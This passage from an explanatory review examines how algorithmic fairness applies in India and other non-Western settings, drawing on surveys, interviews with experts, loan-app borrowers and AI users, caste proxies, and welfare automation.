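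In the scenario about an art project, many Japanese participants picked "Other". Their reasons suggested that they thought an award for students should have nothing to do with the students' parents, so they rejected comparing the groups by any formula. If the survey had forced them to choose one of the four metrics, it would have recorded a preference they didn't have.

### Algorithms that favour disadvantaged groups

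Indian law often requires treatment that is unequal by many fairness metrics. A survey about algorithms that deliberately favour a disadvantaged group is therefore closer to the Indian debate than one that asks people to choose between metrics. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,193 people on algorithms used in hiring and criminal justice. One kind of algorithm ignored demographic groups, another favoured the privileged, and a third, called affirmative, favoured historically marginalised people.

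Participants of every political leaning and identity liked the algorithm that ignored groups and condemned the one that favoured the privileged. They disagreed about the affirmative algorithm, which liberals and racial minorities rated as highly as the one that ignored groups, and conservatives and members of the dominant racial group rated as badly as the one that favoured the privileged.

The experiments compare political and racial groups, not countries, and the same split may not exist between castes. But they show why a single national figure can mislead. Suppose 70% of a minority and 20% of a majority approve of an affirmative hiring program. Overall approval is 30% if the minority makes up a fifth of the sample and 45% if it makes up half, even though each group's views are the same in both cases.

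In an Indian version, the result might depend heavily on how many Dalits, Adivasis and members of Other Backward Classes the researchers recruited. If they used an online panel of mostly city dwellers with smartphones, they could recruit too few people from these groups and report that "Indians" oppose caste preferences. They would have to publish each group's answers separately. They would also have to ask separately about the reasons for a preference, because someone might support it as compensation for past exclusion but reject it for a family that is already rich.

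Lima and colleagues discuss ways to win wider support for affirmative algorithms. This aim is as much political as scientific, and it shows that even these researchers don't treat public opinion as decisive.

### From a bonus to a ration card

A spectator who leaves a lottery winner with six dollars has accepted one inequality between two strangers. Officials can't conclude from her choice that people in her country would tolerate a welfare program that cuts off some families by chance.

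Almås and colleagues made the lottery fair and told everyone how it worked, so that people would judge only the result. The family that lost its grain because a clerk misspelled the mother's name was unlucky, in a sense, but the law had promised it 25 kilograms a month and an official broke that promise. Believing that lottery winners may keep their winnings is therefore no reason to believe that a ration office may withhold the family's grain.

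Spectators also learned nothing about the workers' needs. They knew who had won and why, but not whether one worker was hungry. Metz and Chan would want to know that among the first things. An Indian spectator who left the money alone might have moved all of it if she had known that the loser had three children and nothing to eat. None of the three views describes her, because none takes need into account.

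Group loyalties were also missing from these decisions about two anonymous workers. Research described by Almås and colleagues found that in Georgia and Sierra Leone, people with more exposure to war shared more equally with members of their own group, but not with outsiders. Those decisions might therefore be a poor guide to how a village would divide grain between Dalits and the dominant caste.

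The economists also asked everyone whether the government should reduce the difference between rich and poor. People who had left less inequality between the workers in the six-dollar decision were more likely to say yes. But more redistribution had broad support in most countries, with the United States the most striking exception, so someone can leave a bonus alone and still want the state to do more.

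Policing differs even more from awarding a bonus, because nobody wants to be selected. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 residents, ten of whom carry illegal weapons. In each neighbourhood, a program selects eight of the ten to be searched, but it also selects 20 innocent people in the first and 200 in the second. This satisfies equal opportunity, if "qualified" means carrying a weapon, but innocent people in the second neighbourhood are ten times as likely to be searched. An American or Japanese participant who chose equal opportunity for a prize, where an undeserved win does little harm, might well choose equalised odds here.

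More fundamentally, these experiments cannot show whether people outside the West care more about repair than distribution. The spectators could choose only how much money each worker got, and Sasaki's participants chose rules for selecting people. Nobody could ask for an apology, demand to know who had made a mistake or send the decision back to the people it affected. The experiments therefore could not have detected a preference for any of these, even if a large majority in some country held it.

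Researchers could adapt the design fairly easily. They could describe a family that has lost its rations and randomly vary whether the cause was a spelling mistake, a lottery for scarce grain or a rule the family broke. They could also vary the family's caste and how poor it is. Participants could then choose among responses that cost the government the same amount, such as back payment, a public apology, a hearing in the village or a correction to the whole list, and researchers could see whether people in Bihar and Bavaria choose differently.

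## Interviews with Indian experts and activists

Interviews let people bring up problems the researchers never thought of, rather than choose only from the options written for an experiment. Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021) used interviews to examine whether the assumptions of algorithmic fairness research hold in India. Their paper, *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, shaped the debate that followed. All five authors worked at Google Research.

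Sambasivan and colleagues begin with an American success. Researchers showed that commercial face-recognition programs worked worse for some groups than for others. Some cities then banned the technology, and Amazon suspended police use of its program for a year. Sambasivan and colleagues argue that the measurements could not have achieved this alone. American researchers had public datasets, a standard scale of skin types, and a legal right to request government records. Companies responded to complaints, some politicians understood the technology, and journalists kept writing about it. A researcher who measured the same unfairness in a country without these advantages might not change anything.

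### The 36 respondents

Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed 36 people by video, in English, for an hour each. Eleven were computer scientists, nine were activists and six worked in law or public policy. Five studied the social side of science and technology, and the rest were two development economists, two sociologists and a journalist. All had spent 10 to 30 years working with marginalised communities or on social justice. Twenty-four were based in India and nine in the United States, and 25 of the 36 were men.

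The interview questions covered discrimination in India, how people there make and use technology, what fairness has meant in the country, and which data and laws apply. Two of the researchers sorted the transcripts by theme. The team also used news reports, policy documents, community media and earlier research to examine automated systems and policies in India from 2009 onwards, starting with Aadhaar, the government's biometric identity scheme. Some of the paper's most striking examples come from these sources rather than the interviews.

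### Records that describe somebody else

Fairness metrics assume that each row of a dataset describes one person, but in India a row may describe two people or the wrong person. Many apps identify users by phone number, but women often borrowed phones from relatives, and many people used several SIM cards or changed numbers frequently. When survey workers went door to door, the head of the household, usually a man, often answered for the women, and the workers recorded his answers as the women's.

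Some people had good reasons to mislead the system. One respondent had studied women who borrowed and repaid money in the names of male relatives because they expected credit scoring to be biased against women. Suppose a lender's records show 100 loans to men, but women actually took out 40 of them. The women repaid 38 of their 40 loans (95%) and the men repaid 45 of their 60 (75%). The records credit the women's repayments to men and show that men repaid 83%, so a model trained on them will overrate men. If the lender checked this model for equal opportunity, its records would list the wrong sex for 40 borrowers.

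Other people were missing from the data altogether. About half of Indians had no internet access at the time, most of them women, people in rural areas and Adivasis. Respondents pointed out that the government's compulsory Covid-19 contact-tracing app could not reach hundreds of millions of people. One computer scientist complained that developers chose "rich people problems like cardiac disease and cancer, not poor people's Tuberculosis".

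Data from people who were online could also misrepresent those who weren't. Several apps let users mark places where women might be in danger, and police could use the resulting maps. Respondents worried that the mostly middle-class users tended to mark Dalit, Muslim and slum areas, which could bring more patrols to those areas whether or not they had more crime.

Informal habits also created errors. Auto-rickshaw drivers sometimes cancelled a ride in the app and then carried the passenger for cash, so the company recorded a completed journey as a cancellation. Some overworked data collectors made up answers without speaking to anyone. Residents can catch made-up answers at a social audit, but a developer who downloads the finished dataset cannot check it in this way.

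Respondents thought models worked best for the people with the fullest records, typically middle-class men. Lending apps favoured applicants who called their parents every day or played car-racing games. Microfinance studies have found that women repay loans at high rates, but a woman who shares a phone and doesn't play racing games would look like a poor risk.

### Surnames, postcodes and motorbikes

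Removing caste from a dataset does little good if other columns reveal it, but the columns an American auditor would check first are not always the most revealing ones in India. Sambasivan and colleagues list many Indian proxies, including these:

| Recorded trait | What it may reveal | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Surname | Caste, religion, ethnicity | Some surnames occur at both ends of the caste ranking |
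| Postcode | Caste, religion, class | Slums and expensive flats may share one |
| Traditional occupation | Caste, religion, sex | Many people no longer do their family's traditional work |
| Spending on beef or pork | Religion, caste | Diets vary within every group |
| Owning a motorbike | Wealth | It suggests wealth in a village but not in Mumbai |
| Distance travelled | Sex, disability | Women may travel less because of danger or cost |
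| Skin tone | Caste, class, ethnicity | It tracks Indian groups less closely than it tracks race in the West |

Surnames are the best-known proxy for caste. The India Forum's *Algorithms Don't Need Your Surname to Guess Your Caste. That's a Problem* (2026) describes a 2007 experiment in which Sukhadeo Thorat and Paul Attewell sent identical job applications to more than 500 Indian companies under different surnames. Applicants with Dalit surnames got interviews about two-thirds as often as those with upper-caste surnames. Some public bodies have since hidden surnames from interview panels. The essay argues that a hiring program would still infer caste from an applicant's address, school, father's job and gaps in employment. It cites no test showing this in an Indian hiring program, but the prediction fits what is known about such models.

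A surname is less reliable for an auditor who needs to know each person's caste. When Singh, Das and colleagues (2026) compiled Indian names to test image software in *Beyond Categories of Caste*, they needed separate categories for surnames found in both upper and lower castes and for people with no surname. Mistakes about who belongs to which caste usually make discrimination look milder than it is. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants, 200 of them Dalits, and approves 30% of the Dalits and 60% of the others, a gap of 30 points. If the auditor's surname list correctly identifies 120 of the Dalits, misses 80, and wrongly labels 40 other people as Dalits, she will calculate approval rates of 37.5% for those labeled Dalits and about 57% for everyone else, a gap of less than 20 points.

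Experts disagree about how much Indian postcodes reveal about the people who live in them. Sambasivan and colleagues say that many Indian postcodes mix rich and poor, whereas American ones are fairly homogeneous because of past segregation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says that Indian postcodes, known as PIN codes, encode caste because they record patterns of settlement. Both may be right, depending on the place. India has roughly 19,000 PIN codes, so the average one covers more than 70,000 people. A PIN code can distinguish a group of Adivasi villages from a wealthy suburb, but the Dalit quarter of a village will normally have the same code as the dominant-caste streets next to it. A lending app that reads the phone's location could tell the two apart, and an auditor who compared only PIN codes would not notice.

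Categories can also fail in ways that cannot be found by checking a list of proxies. Hijras, a marginalised community of intersex and transgender people, may live together. One respondent warned that a model built around family units could treat such a household as fraudulent or fail to count it.

### Lower standards and nobody to complain to

Many respondents thought that companies and governments, both Indian and foreign, tested products on Indians that they would not have dared to use on richer customers. They described Indian users as "petri dishes" for models. A large population with many languages is useful for improving software, and weak enforcement made it easy to experiment.

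Sanitation workers in cities such as Panchkula and Nagpur, many of them Dalits, had to wear trackers with a camera, a microphone and GPS. Some women avoided using the toilet for fear of the camera, or waited for the battery to die before going home. The trackers also gave supervisors from dominant castes more power over the workers.

Recourse was poor even for ordinary complaints. One respondent described a blind passenger who had chosen to pay for a ride electronically. The driver insisted on cash and left, and the passenger had no way to report him. Companies sometimes recognised a problem only after an activist contacted an employee.

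A widow whose welfare pension stopped could once go to a local official or frontline worker who knew her and might be able to fix it. Respondents said that automated systems removed these people from the process. If a central server makes the decision, one explained, communities "don't know who to go to to fix the problem".

Under the old arrangement, an official who knew the widow also knew her caste and could hold it against her. A Dalit widow whose local clerk despised her might have preferred a distant computer, at least until it made a mistake. She needs someone who can correct the record, and someone outside the village to appeal to if that person refuses.

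Nearly all respondents also said that the people who make AI, including those in India, are very distant from the communities their systems affect. They described Indian AI engineers as largely men from privileged classes and castes who thought they had succeeded purely on merit. A legal researcher added that these engineers did not question caste when they moved to Silicon Valley, and that their white colleagues knew too little about it to notice the harm.

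### Too much trust in automation

Respondents thought officials trusted AI because they saw it as a modern solution to the long-standing problem of slow and wasteful public services. In a 2019 international survey, the Indian public was the most likely to call AI exciting and mostly good for society. But the systems did not always deserve this confidence. Delhi's police, for example, used a face-recognition program that reportedly had very low accuracy and could not tell boys from girls.

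When face recognition software searches police photographs, its matches depend on whom the police have arrested, though an official statement defended its use against protesters in 2020 by saying that it "does not see faith". In 2015, Muslims were 14% of India's population and 20% of prisoners awaiting trial, and Dalits and Adivasis were 25% of the population and 34% of those prisoners.

Outsiders found these claims hard to check. Western researchers often complain that AI is a "black box" whose reasoning even its designers can't follow, but they can usually see its output. One technology-policy researcher in India asked, "What happens when you don't have the output?" Testing an algorithm for equal opportunity requires only each person's group, decision and true outcome, but an Indian auditor might be unable to find out even these.

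The one journalist among the respondents said that Indian technology reporters mostly covered business, and admitted, "We don't ask tough questions of the state or tech companies."

### Reservations and a three-part programme

Nearly all 36 respondents brought up reservations as a technique for making algorithms fair. Sambasivan and colleagues call reservations restorative, a label that fits them poorly, but they also identify a technical problem that economists had studied for years and fairness researchers had mostly ignored. Indian university admissions match students to hundreds of courses at once, using their marks, their ranked preferences and several quotas, whereas a lender can decide on each applicant separately. A student who takes a place in engineering frees one in physics for someone else, so changing one quota can alter admissions in courses it does not cover.

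*How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025) treats reservations as a requirement of parity between groups, which existing metrics can measure. That reading is too simple for India's vertical quotas, because Dalits who win open seats on their marks do not use up the reserved ones. The paper also cites *Lt. Col. Nitisha v. Union of India*, in which India's Supreme Court held in March 2021 that indirect discrimination against women is unconstitutional even without proof of intent. This closely resembles the American doctrine of disparate impact, so at least one legal idea behind the metrics now has an Indian counterpart.

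Sambasivan and colleagues propose a programme with three parts:

- **Recontextualising**: researchers should test systems for bias by caste, religion and other Indian categories, and distrust Indian datasets until they have checked them. They should also work with the people who collect the data, and consider letting communities give or refuse consent together.
- **Empowering**: the communities a system affects should help decide which problem it solves and what counts as fair. People should be able to use it on a cheap phone or through a trusted helper, without reading English.
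- **Enabling**: researchers should form partnerships with journalists, campaigners, courts and policymakers who can hold the makers of AI to account, and should publish their own failures.

They warn that a company that only adjusts a model's outputs for India may be doing "window dressing". Police in eight states used a Western face-recognition system that its supplier had retrained on photographs of Indian film stars to reduce bias. Most film stars are light-skinned and conventionally attractive, so this was a poor sample of Indians. Even if the photographs had been perfectly representative, an arrested woman would not have been able to find out why the program had matched her face, or to challenge the match.

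The programme shows what is missing better than it sets priorities. It doesn't specify who should pay, or which part a ministry should start with if it can afford only one. A company could easily do the testing, leave the other two parts to somebody else and still cite the paper in its publicity.

### What 36 experts can establish

The claims in the paper need different amounts of evidence. One reliable witness is enough to establish that some men answer surveys for their wives, but it would take a survey to find out how often they do it. To learn whether most Indians think quotas are fair, researchers would have to ask Indians from every caste. These interviews are very useful for showing that a practice exists, but they can't settle how common it is or what most Indians think.

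Sambasivan and colleagues chose respondents for their expertise on injustice. This was the right choice for an exploratory study, but it also made respondents likely to report a lot of injustice. All of them spoke English, which only about 10% of Indians understand, according to the paper. The paper reports the respondents' sex and location but not their caste, although caste is central to its argument. It also attributes findings to "many", "several" or "a few" respondents, so a reader can't tell whether "many" means 12 people or 30.

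Experts and the public can rank values differently. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) describes an American comparison in which people who build AI were more likely to put fairness ahead of performance, while the general public prioritized safety and privacy. Indian activists might differ similarly from Indian villagers. In later studies, researchers have asked ordinary users directly.

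The paper doesn't test the charge of double standards. An investigator could do so by sending the same complaint to one company from Indian and American accounts and recording how long each took to get an answer. Respondents' impressions are a good reason to suspect unequal treatment, but they don't show how large it was. Respondents also knew that their interviewers worked for Google, which may have made some of them more guarded about the company.

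### Weak institutions or different values?

Most of the paper's findings concern institutional differences, although it is often cited as evidence that Indians have a different idea of fairness. An institutional difference exists when people in two countries would accept the same standard, but one country lacks the records, laws or offices needed to apply it. A moral difference exists when they would want different standards even if both countries had all of these. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether a complaint would remain if India had accurate data, a working appeals office and an inquisitive press.

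| Finding | With good records and institutions | Kind of difference |
|---|---|---|
| Records confuse people who share a phone | The complaint disappears | Institutional |
| Audits leave out caste | Auditors could apply the usual metrics to caste | Institutional |
| People wrongly refused can't get a correction | The complaint disappears | Institutional |
| Officials and reporters trust AI too readily | Failures would become public sooner | Institutional |
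| Indian users get worse products and support | Regulators could demand equal treatment | Institutional |
| Quotas should guide fair algorithms | Some supporters would still want quotas | Partly moral |
| People consent because they trust the data collector | Some might still prefer consent through a relationship | Partly moral |

Respondents were angry that companies treated Indians worse than Americans. Their complaint about double standards depends on Indians and Americans being entitled to the same things.

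Reservations are the best candidate for a moral difference, but the paper doesn't separate the respondents' reasons for supporting them. Someone who wants quotas because employers still discriminate might stop supporting them if the discrimination ended, while someone who sees them as compensation for past wrongs would not, at least not immediately. Americans also argue bitterly about affirmative action, so people disagree about such policies within both India and the United States.

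Respondents said villagers often consented to give data because they respected the local worker who asked, but this trust may not extend to a company that later trains a model on the answers. A standard consent form treats the decision as a contract between an individual and an organisation. Sambasivan and colleagues suggest that consent could instead pass through a chain of personal relationships, provided each person hears what might happen to the data. This approach would serve some of the same purpose as the standard form.

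Most of the paper's material on other ideas of justice comes from its review of earlier research, not from the interviews. The review contrasts Ambedkar with Rawls, says that traditional societies often value restorative justice, and cites the experiments with children without mentioning the Ugandan result.

An earlier workshop paper, *Non-portability of Algorithmic Fairness in India* (Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues, 2020), suggests that designers could draw on the justice systems of Adivasis, on the Hindu ideas of *dharma* (social ethics) and *karma* (action), or on the *sangha*, a form of community that Ambedkar favoured. It adds that Dalits sometimes reject Hindu concepts for reinforcing hierarchy. It makes the suggestion in one sentence, without explaining what any of these ideas would require of a lending model, and the suggestion does not appear in the 2021 paper.

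A critic could object that this sorting is too simple, because caste shapes the institutions. Clerks may misspell Dalit names because they don't think Dalits matter, and a better database won't change their minds. Sambasivan and colleagues quote Ambedkar's view that political reform is impossible without social reform. Singh and colleagues argue that caste is a relationship people keep recreating in daily life, so researchers who treat it as a label to add to a dataset will miss much of the harm.

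The objection is right about the cause of many bad records. But the family with the misspelled name wants the clerk to correct it and give them the grain the law promises, and people in most countries would recognise that as fair. The moral conflict here is between Indians in the same village, some of whom accept caste and some of whom reject it.

Companies can do damage by confusing the two kinds of difference. A manager who hears that "fairness means something else in India" may decide that Indian customers don't expect an appeals office. An engineer who assumes that every difference comes from bad data may see a hiring model's preference for Dalits as "bias" and keep trying to remove it, even though the law requires it.

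### What has changed since 2020

Some of these institutional findings are out of date, including the claim that half of India is offline. By 2025 the country had 958 million active internet users, according to an industry survey reported in Business Today's *India's internet user base tops 950 million* (2026). About 579 million people, or 38% of the population, were not active users.

Internet use among Indian women has risen quickly, but the gap between men and women has shrunk only from about 18 percentage points to 16. News On AIR's *NFHS-6 records gains in maternal and child health* (2026) reports that the share of women who had ever used the internet rose from 33.3% to 64.3% between the last two national health surveys, the later of which took place in 2023–24. Men's use rose from 51.2% to 80.5% over the same period, according to figures published by the Consulate General of India, São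 Paulo (2026).

People also still share phones. The Ministry of Statistics and Programme Implementation's *Results of Comprehensive Modular Survey* (2025) covered about 142,000 people in nearly 35,000 households. The table gives its figures for people aged 15 and over.

| Group | Used the internet in the past three months | Used a mobile phone in the past three months | Own a mobile phone |
|---|---|---|---|
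| Rural men | 72.1% | 89.5% | 80.7% |
| Rural women | 57.6% | 76.3% | 48.4% |
| Urban men | 85.5% | 95.0% | 90.0% |
| Urban women | 74.0% | 86.8% | 71.8% |

More than a third of the rural women who use a phone don't own one, compared with about a tenth of rural men. When several people shared a phone, the survey counted whoever used it most as the owner. An app that assumes each phone number has only one user will still confuse many rural women with their relatives, and may now do so more often because so many more of these women are online.

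Press coverage has changed more than anything else on the list. In 2024, Tapasya, Sambhav and Joshi investigated a state welfare system in *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in Telangana*, the kind of reporting that respondents had said Indian journalists did not do. Amnesty International (2024) then investigated the same system. Rebelo (2025) wrote a step-by-step guide to such investigations for other journalists, *How to hold algorithms accountable in India*. *We need to remove the halo around AI* (2026), an interview in the Indian outlet BehanBox, criticises the dominance of technology companies at the country's AI summit. CNA's *Modi faces challenge from activists over surveillance at India youth protest* (2026) reports that activists took the police to court in July 2026 over surveillance at the protest.

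The 2020 paper found that algorithmic fairness was not a mainstream subject in Indian universities, a gap that Indian academics have begun to fill. The Indian Institute of Technology Madras now has a Centre for Responsible AI, which worked with a legal think-tank on *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (2024). Researchers can also use *FairI Tales* (2025), a public set of tests for language models' bias against Indian groups.

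Reporters now ask tougher questions but don't always get answers. The Pulitzer Center, an American organisation that supported the Telangana investigation, says the government had disclosed no evidence that its welfare algorithms were accurate. It also relays a reporter's account of requesting official files and winning an appeal, but never receiving them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reported in October 2026 that no AI system in use in India had public performance figures broken down by caste. Collecting those figures would also be risky, because somebody could misuse a list of customers' castes.

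### What later interviews add

For *India's AI Governance Landscape*, a study of elites, Mehrotra and Hladikova (2026) interviewed 14 people, mostly officials, AI developers and professionals, but also a farmer. India had chosen voluntary guidelines for AI over a binding law, and the officials and developers generally liked this approach because it let projects move quickly. A doctor and an army officer wanted stricter rules in their own fields. Mehrotra and Hladikova conclude that voluntary governance leaves vulnerable people without meaningful recourse, which agrees with the 2021 study.

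The interviews are weaker confirmation of the 2021 paper than they appear, because the interviewees may have learned their answers from it. A think-tank researcher listed unreliable data, double standards and "unquestioning aspiration" as India's problems, in the same order and nearly the same words as the paper's abstract. Other interviewees repeated its figure for English speakers and its remark that poor people are also "document-poor". The paper's findings may simply have become common knowledge among Indian experts, but the interviews still wouldn't confirm them independently.

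In the newer interviews, an academic pointed out that India's national AI strategy acknowledges contributions from Nvidia, Intel, IBM, McKinsey and Accenture, and that a later document on responsible AI acknowledges experts from Google. Foreign companies may have helped decide what officials mean when they call for AI that fits "local values". Only two of the 14 participants mentioned caste by name. One was a program manager at an AI developer, whom Mehrotra and Hladikova had counted among those satisfied with voluntary rules.

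The doctor said that in some rural areas, relatives or community elders take a large part in medical decisions, and patients may not be used to making choices about their data alone. This may be a real moral difference that better records would not remove, and a consent screen addressed to one patient might be wrong for such a family. But the doctor was speaking for the patients, and a young woman whose elders decide about her treatment might describe the arrangement differently.

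## Interviews and surveys of people who use or are judged by AI systems

Indians often judge AI systems more favorably than the experts who speak on their behalf. For research published in 2022, a team interviewed 32 people in India and surveyed 459. Of those surveyed, 79.2% were willing to accept an AI system's decisions. The researchers called this "AI authority" because people let a system influence their actions without much evidence that it worked. Users had faith in AI, forgave it when it failed, felt grateful to it and blamed themselves for bad results. The experts whom Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed had noticed the same trust but considered it dangerous.

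Later surveys also found high trust in AI among Indians. *In AI India Trusts*, an article in Open magazine about a survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, reports that 76% of Indian respondents were willing to trust AI, compared with an average of 46%. In Ipsos' *AI Monitor 2026* (2026), 80% of Indian respondents trusted AI not to discriminate, and 63% trusted it fully without checking its output.

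These figures are weak evidence of what poor Indians think. In the 47-country survey, 92% of the Indian respondents used AI, although about 38% of the population was not active online in 2025. The survey therefore probably missed many of the people who depend on ration lists and state pensions. The Ipsos figures are about AI in general, and someone who uses a chatbot to draft letters can say she trusts it even if a machine has never refused her anything. High trust is also not unique to India. Open notes that people in emerging economies generally trusted AI more than people in developed ones.

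In October 2025 CNTI (2026), a research centre that studies news and technology, interviewed 53 people in India and the United States about getting information from chatbots. The interviewees often assumed that a chatbot had read and understood the pages it linked to, so they expected its answers to match those pages. But they were early adopters who had chosen to use chatbots and could stop whenever they liked. Recent interviews with Indian workers, patients, farmers or welfare claimants about the systems that judge them are much harder to find. A 2022 study of loan apps is still some of the best evidence on what it is like to depend on such a system.

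### Borrowers who felt indebted to an app

For *How Platform-User Power Relations Shape Algorithmic Accountability* (2022), Ramesh, Wang and colleagues interviewed 29 people, mostly from Karnataka and Tamil Nadu, who had used apps that approve small loans within minutes. The apps estimate risk partly from data on the borrower's phone. The 16 men and 13 women included tailors, carpenters and taxi drivers, and all had lost income in the pandemic. The researchers asked them about their finances, their experience of borrowing and what they thought justice meant in lending.

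The borrowers had good reasons to like the apps. Banks asked for guarantors and documents that several borrowers did not have. A local moneylender had harassed one borrower and charged 500 rupees for a one-month loan of 2,000, whereas an app charged 300 rupees and allowed three months to repay. Asking relatives for money could be humiliating. When one mother asked hers for help with school fees, they told her to move the child to a free government school.

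Borrowers' gratitude then turned into a sense of obligation. They accepted terms they had not read and let the apps see their contacts, photos and location. One compared sharing this data to pledging gold for a loan, saying that "digitally we have to pledge all our information". The apps often kept 20–25% of the loan as fees, so someone who borrowed 10,000 rupees might receive 7,500 and owe 10,000 before any interest. One man defended the high fees because they paid the company's staff.

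Some of the lenders were predatory. When one man fell behind, the lender sent his photograph and details to his friends and family. He lost friends and his job, and at one point attempted suicide. Yet few of the 29 criticised the apps. Another borrower who had suffered abuse regretted not having thought harder about repayment. A woman who was turned down by an app without explanation assumed she had made a typing mistake.

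Almost all of the borrowers thought that justice required repaying a loan whatever its terms, and that a defaulter cheats the lender. One expected punishment from Allah for defaulting. This view has some support in Ubuntu and Confucian ethics, which also give weight to what people owe those who have helped them. But a friend who lends you money also owes you some patience if you lose your job, and the predatory lenders recognised no such duty.

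The borrowers' views on discrimination were less clear. One, who identified as dark-skinned, praised the app, saying "It does not see caste or religion or skin color". But the same person also talked about using another app to lighten their face in photographs, in case the lender's software worked badly on dark skin. A pollster would probably have counted this borrower as trusting AI not to discriminate. A woman borrowed through her husband's phone because she suspected that men got higher limits, and she recommended the trick to a friend.

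The sample is small, and a few features of the study may have made the answers more favourable. Several people took part to thank the loan companies. Each participant received 1,500 rupees, three times the smallest loans on offer, which may have made some of them polite. Ramesh and colleagues also acknowledge that the main interviewer's name and dialect revealed a privileged caste and class, which could have affected participants' answers.

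Other borrowers did complain. Karnav Shah, the founder of an Indian consumer-rights group, told the journalist Rina Chandran that he was surprised by the number of complaints about digital lenders. Most were about unauthorised lenders that misused data or harassed people, and some were about unexplained refusals. Shah pointed out that a bank's customers can at least talk to the manager. People who write to a consumer group have already decided that somebody else is at fault, so they don't represent the typical borrower any more than the 29 do.

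The market has also changed since the study. In 2022 India's central bank told lenders to stop their apps from reading borrowers' contacts and call logs. A borrower whose lender obeys the rules should now face less risk of the lender messaging everyone she knows.

### Extra work in Kenya and Nigeria

Two people can get the same result from an AI system even though one had to work much harder for it. In *Alignment Debt*, Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025) use the title phrase for the extra work users must do when developers have built an AI system for somewhere else. They asked 411 AI users, 282 in Kenya and 129 in Nigeria, what challenges or concerns they had with AI tools, and sorted the answers from 385 of them into four kinds.

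| Kind of problem | Users who reported it | Most common complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Language and culture | 51.9% | It misunderstands my accent or language (29.0%) |
| Internet connection | 43.1% | It needs a stronger signal (29.2%) |
| Reliability | 33.8% | It doesn't give its sources or reasoning (19.0%) |
| Prompting | 14.0% | I struggle to make it understand me (14.0%) |

About 85% of the 411 respondents checked AI answers against another source, usually Google. Those who complained about reliability were more likely to check than the rest (91.5% versus 80.8%). Those with connection problems seemed less likely to check (80.7% versus 87.2%), though that difference could be due to chance. A real difference would make sense, because checking an answer online also requires a connection.

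Oyemike and colleagues report that all 385 respondents had at least one of these problems, but this had to be true because they left out the 26 people who had ticked only a privacy concern or "Other". The question also invited complaints. A more serious limitation is that nobody asked Americans or Germans the same question, and they might also say that chatbots give wrong answers and hide their sources. The respondents were young and well educated, and most used AI every day. Oyemike and colleagues expect older and less educated people to have a harder time, which is likely but untested here.

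Their main idea holds despite these problems, because a fairness metric can easily miss this kind of burden. Suppose a pension office uses a voice system that approves 90 of every 100 eligible callers in each of two language groups. Callers in Group 1 finish in five minutes, while callers in Group 2 repeat themselves for half an hour, at their own expense, before the software recognizes their speech. The system satisfies equal opportunity exactly, even though people in Group 2 spend six times as long getting the same pension.

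In health care, African experts and the African public seem to have different concerns about AI. Mercy Asiedu and colleagues (2024) asked 672 members of the public and 28 experts about AI, health and colonialism. The experts generally agreed that colonial history matters to how people develop and use AI in Africa. Most of the public saw no direct link between AI and colonialism, although participants named colonial history, country of origin and national income as possible sources of bias. Oyemike and colleagues cite this work for its argument that Western fairness metrics do not adequately capture African priorities. A hospital that consulted only the experts would probably overestimate how much its patients think about colonialism, though bias with a colonial history can harm patients who don't know that history.

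### Control or connection?

*How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people. Each participant read about one imaginary AI system, such as a program that runs a home, helps a student learn or protects endangered animals. Participants then rated how important it was for people to control the system and to feel connected with it, and chose between pairs of descriptions of an ideal AI.

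| | European American | African American | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control (1 to 5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Importance of connection (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| Preferred an AI with feelings | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| Preferred an AI that also needs care from people | 17% | 31% | 59% |

The groups differed most on what kind of thing an AI should be. They differed much less on control, where cultural group accounted for about 5% of the variation in answers, compared with 17% for connection. Chinese respondents still rated control well above the middle of the scale. African Americans were close to European Americans on control but fell between European Americans and Chinese respondents on connection, so some of this variation exists within the United States.

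The Chinese group was younger and 70% male, but the differences remained when Ge and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, income and familiarity with AI. The measures were new, and the researchers call their findings preliminary. None of the six imaginary systems refused anybody a loan or stopped a pension. Someone who wants a friendly, independent assistant at home may still want to overrule a machine that stops her mother's pension, and the study is not evidence that Chinese people care less about being able to do so.

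A Bangladeshi team has designed a survey that asks about fairness more directly. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (Rasel, Amlan et al., 2025) describes five situations involving ride-sharing, beauty filters, advertisements, educational recommendations and AI assistants. Participants judge each one in Bangla or English, and can fill in a paper form or get help reading the questions. The team aimed to recruit 450 to 500 people, at least a quarter of them from rural areas.

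The paper contains no numerical results because the team was still collecting answers when it appeared in August 2025. Its conclusion mentions concern about bias and a wish for more control and accountability. It describes the participants as mainly university students, although the plan was to include homemakers and informal workers. A student's complaint about how a beauty filter changes her face is legitimate, but it is a poor guide to what a farmer thinks about being turned down by a bank's model.

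### Expectations that recur

Most of the people in these studies wanted some form of respect. The Indian borrowers had found it in an app, because the alternative was a moneylender at the door or a lecture from an uncle. British people who discussed automated decisions also wanted respect, but they saw the machine as the threat to it. Reuben Binns and colleagues (2018) took the title of their paper from the complaint that "It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage". The two groups seem to disagree mainly about where respect is likely to come from, and British applicants might also prefer the app if their alternative were a moneylender.

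People also want someone to appeal to, as Shah's remark about bank managers illustrates for India. In a Western experiment by Yurrita and colleagues (2023), summarised by Rasel and colleagues, 267 people judged a fictional loan decision. The process seemed fairer to them when the decision could be contested, but the researchers found no evidence that human oversight made it seem fairer. A ministry that assigns a clerk to oversee automated decisions may therefore do little to make them seem fairer unless the clerk can change the result.

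The wish to use one's own language is clearest in Kenya and Nigeria, where more than a quarter of users said AI misunderstood their accent or language. Some Indian borrowers needed relatives to help them through an application. AI misunderstands Western users too. American researchers reported in 2020 that commercial speech-recognition programs made far more mistakes with black speakers than with white ones.

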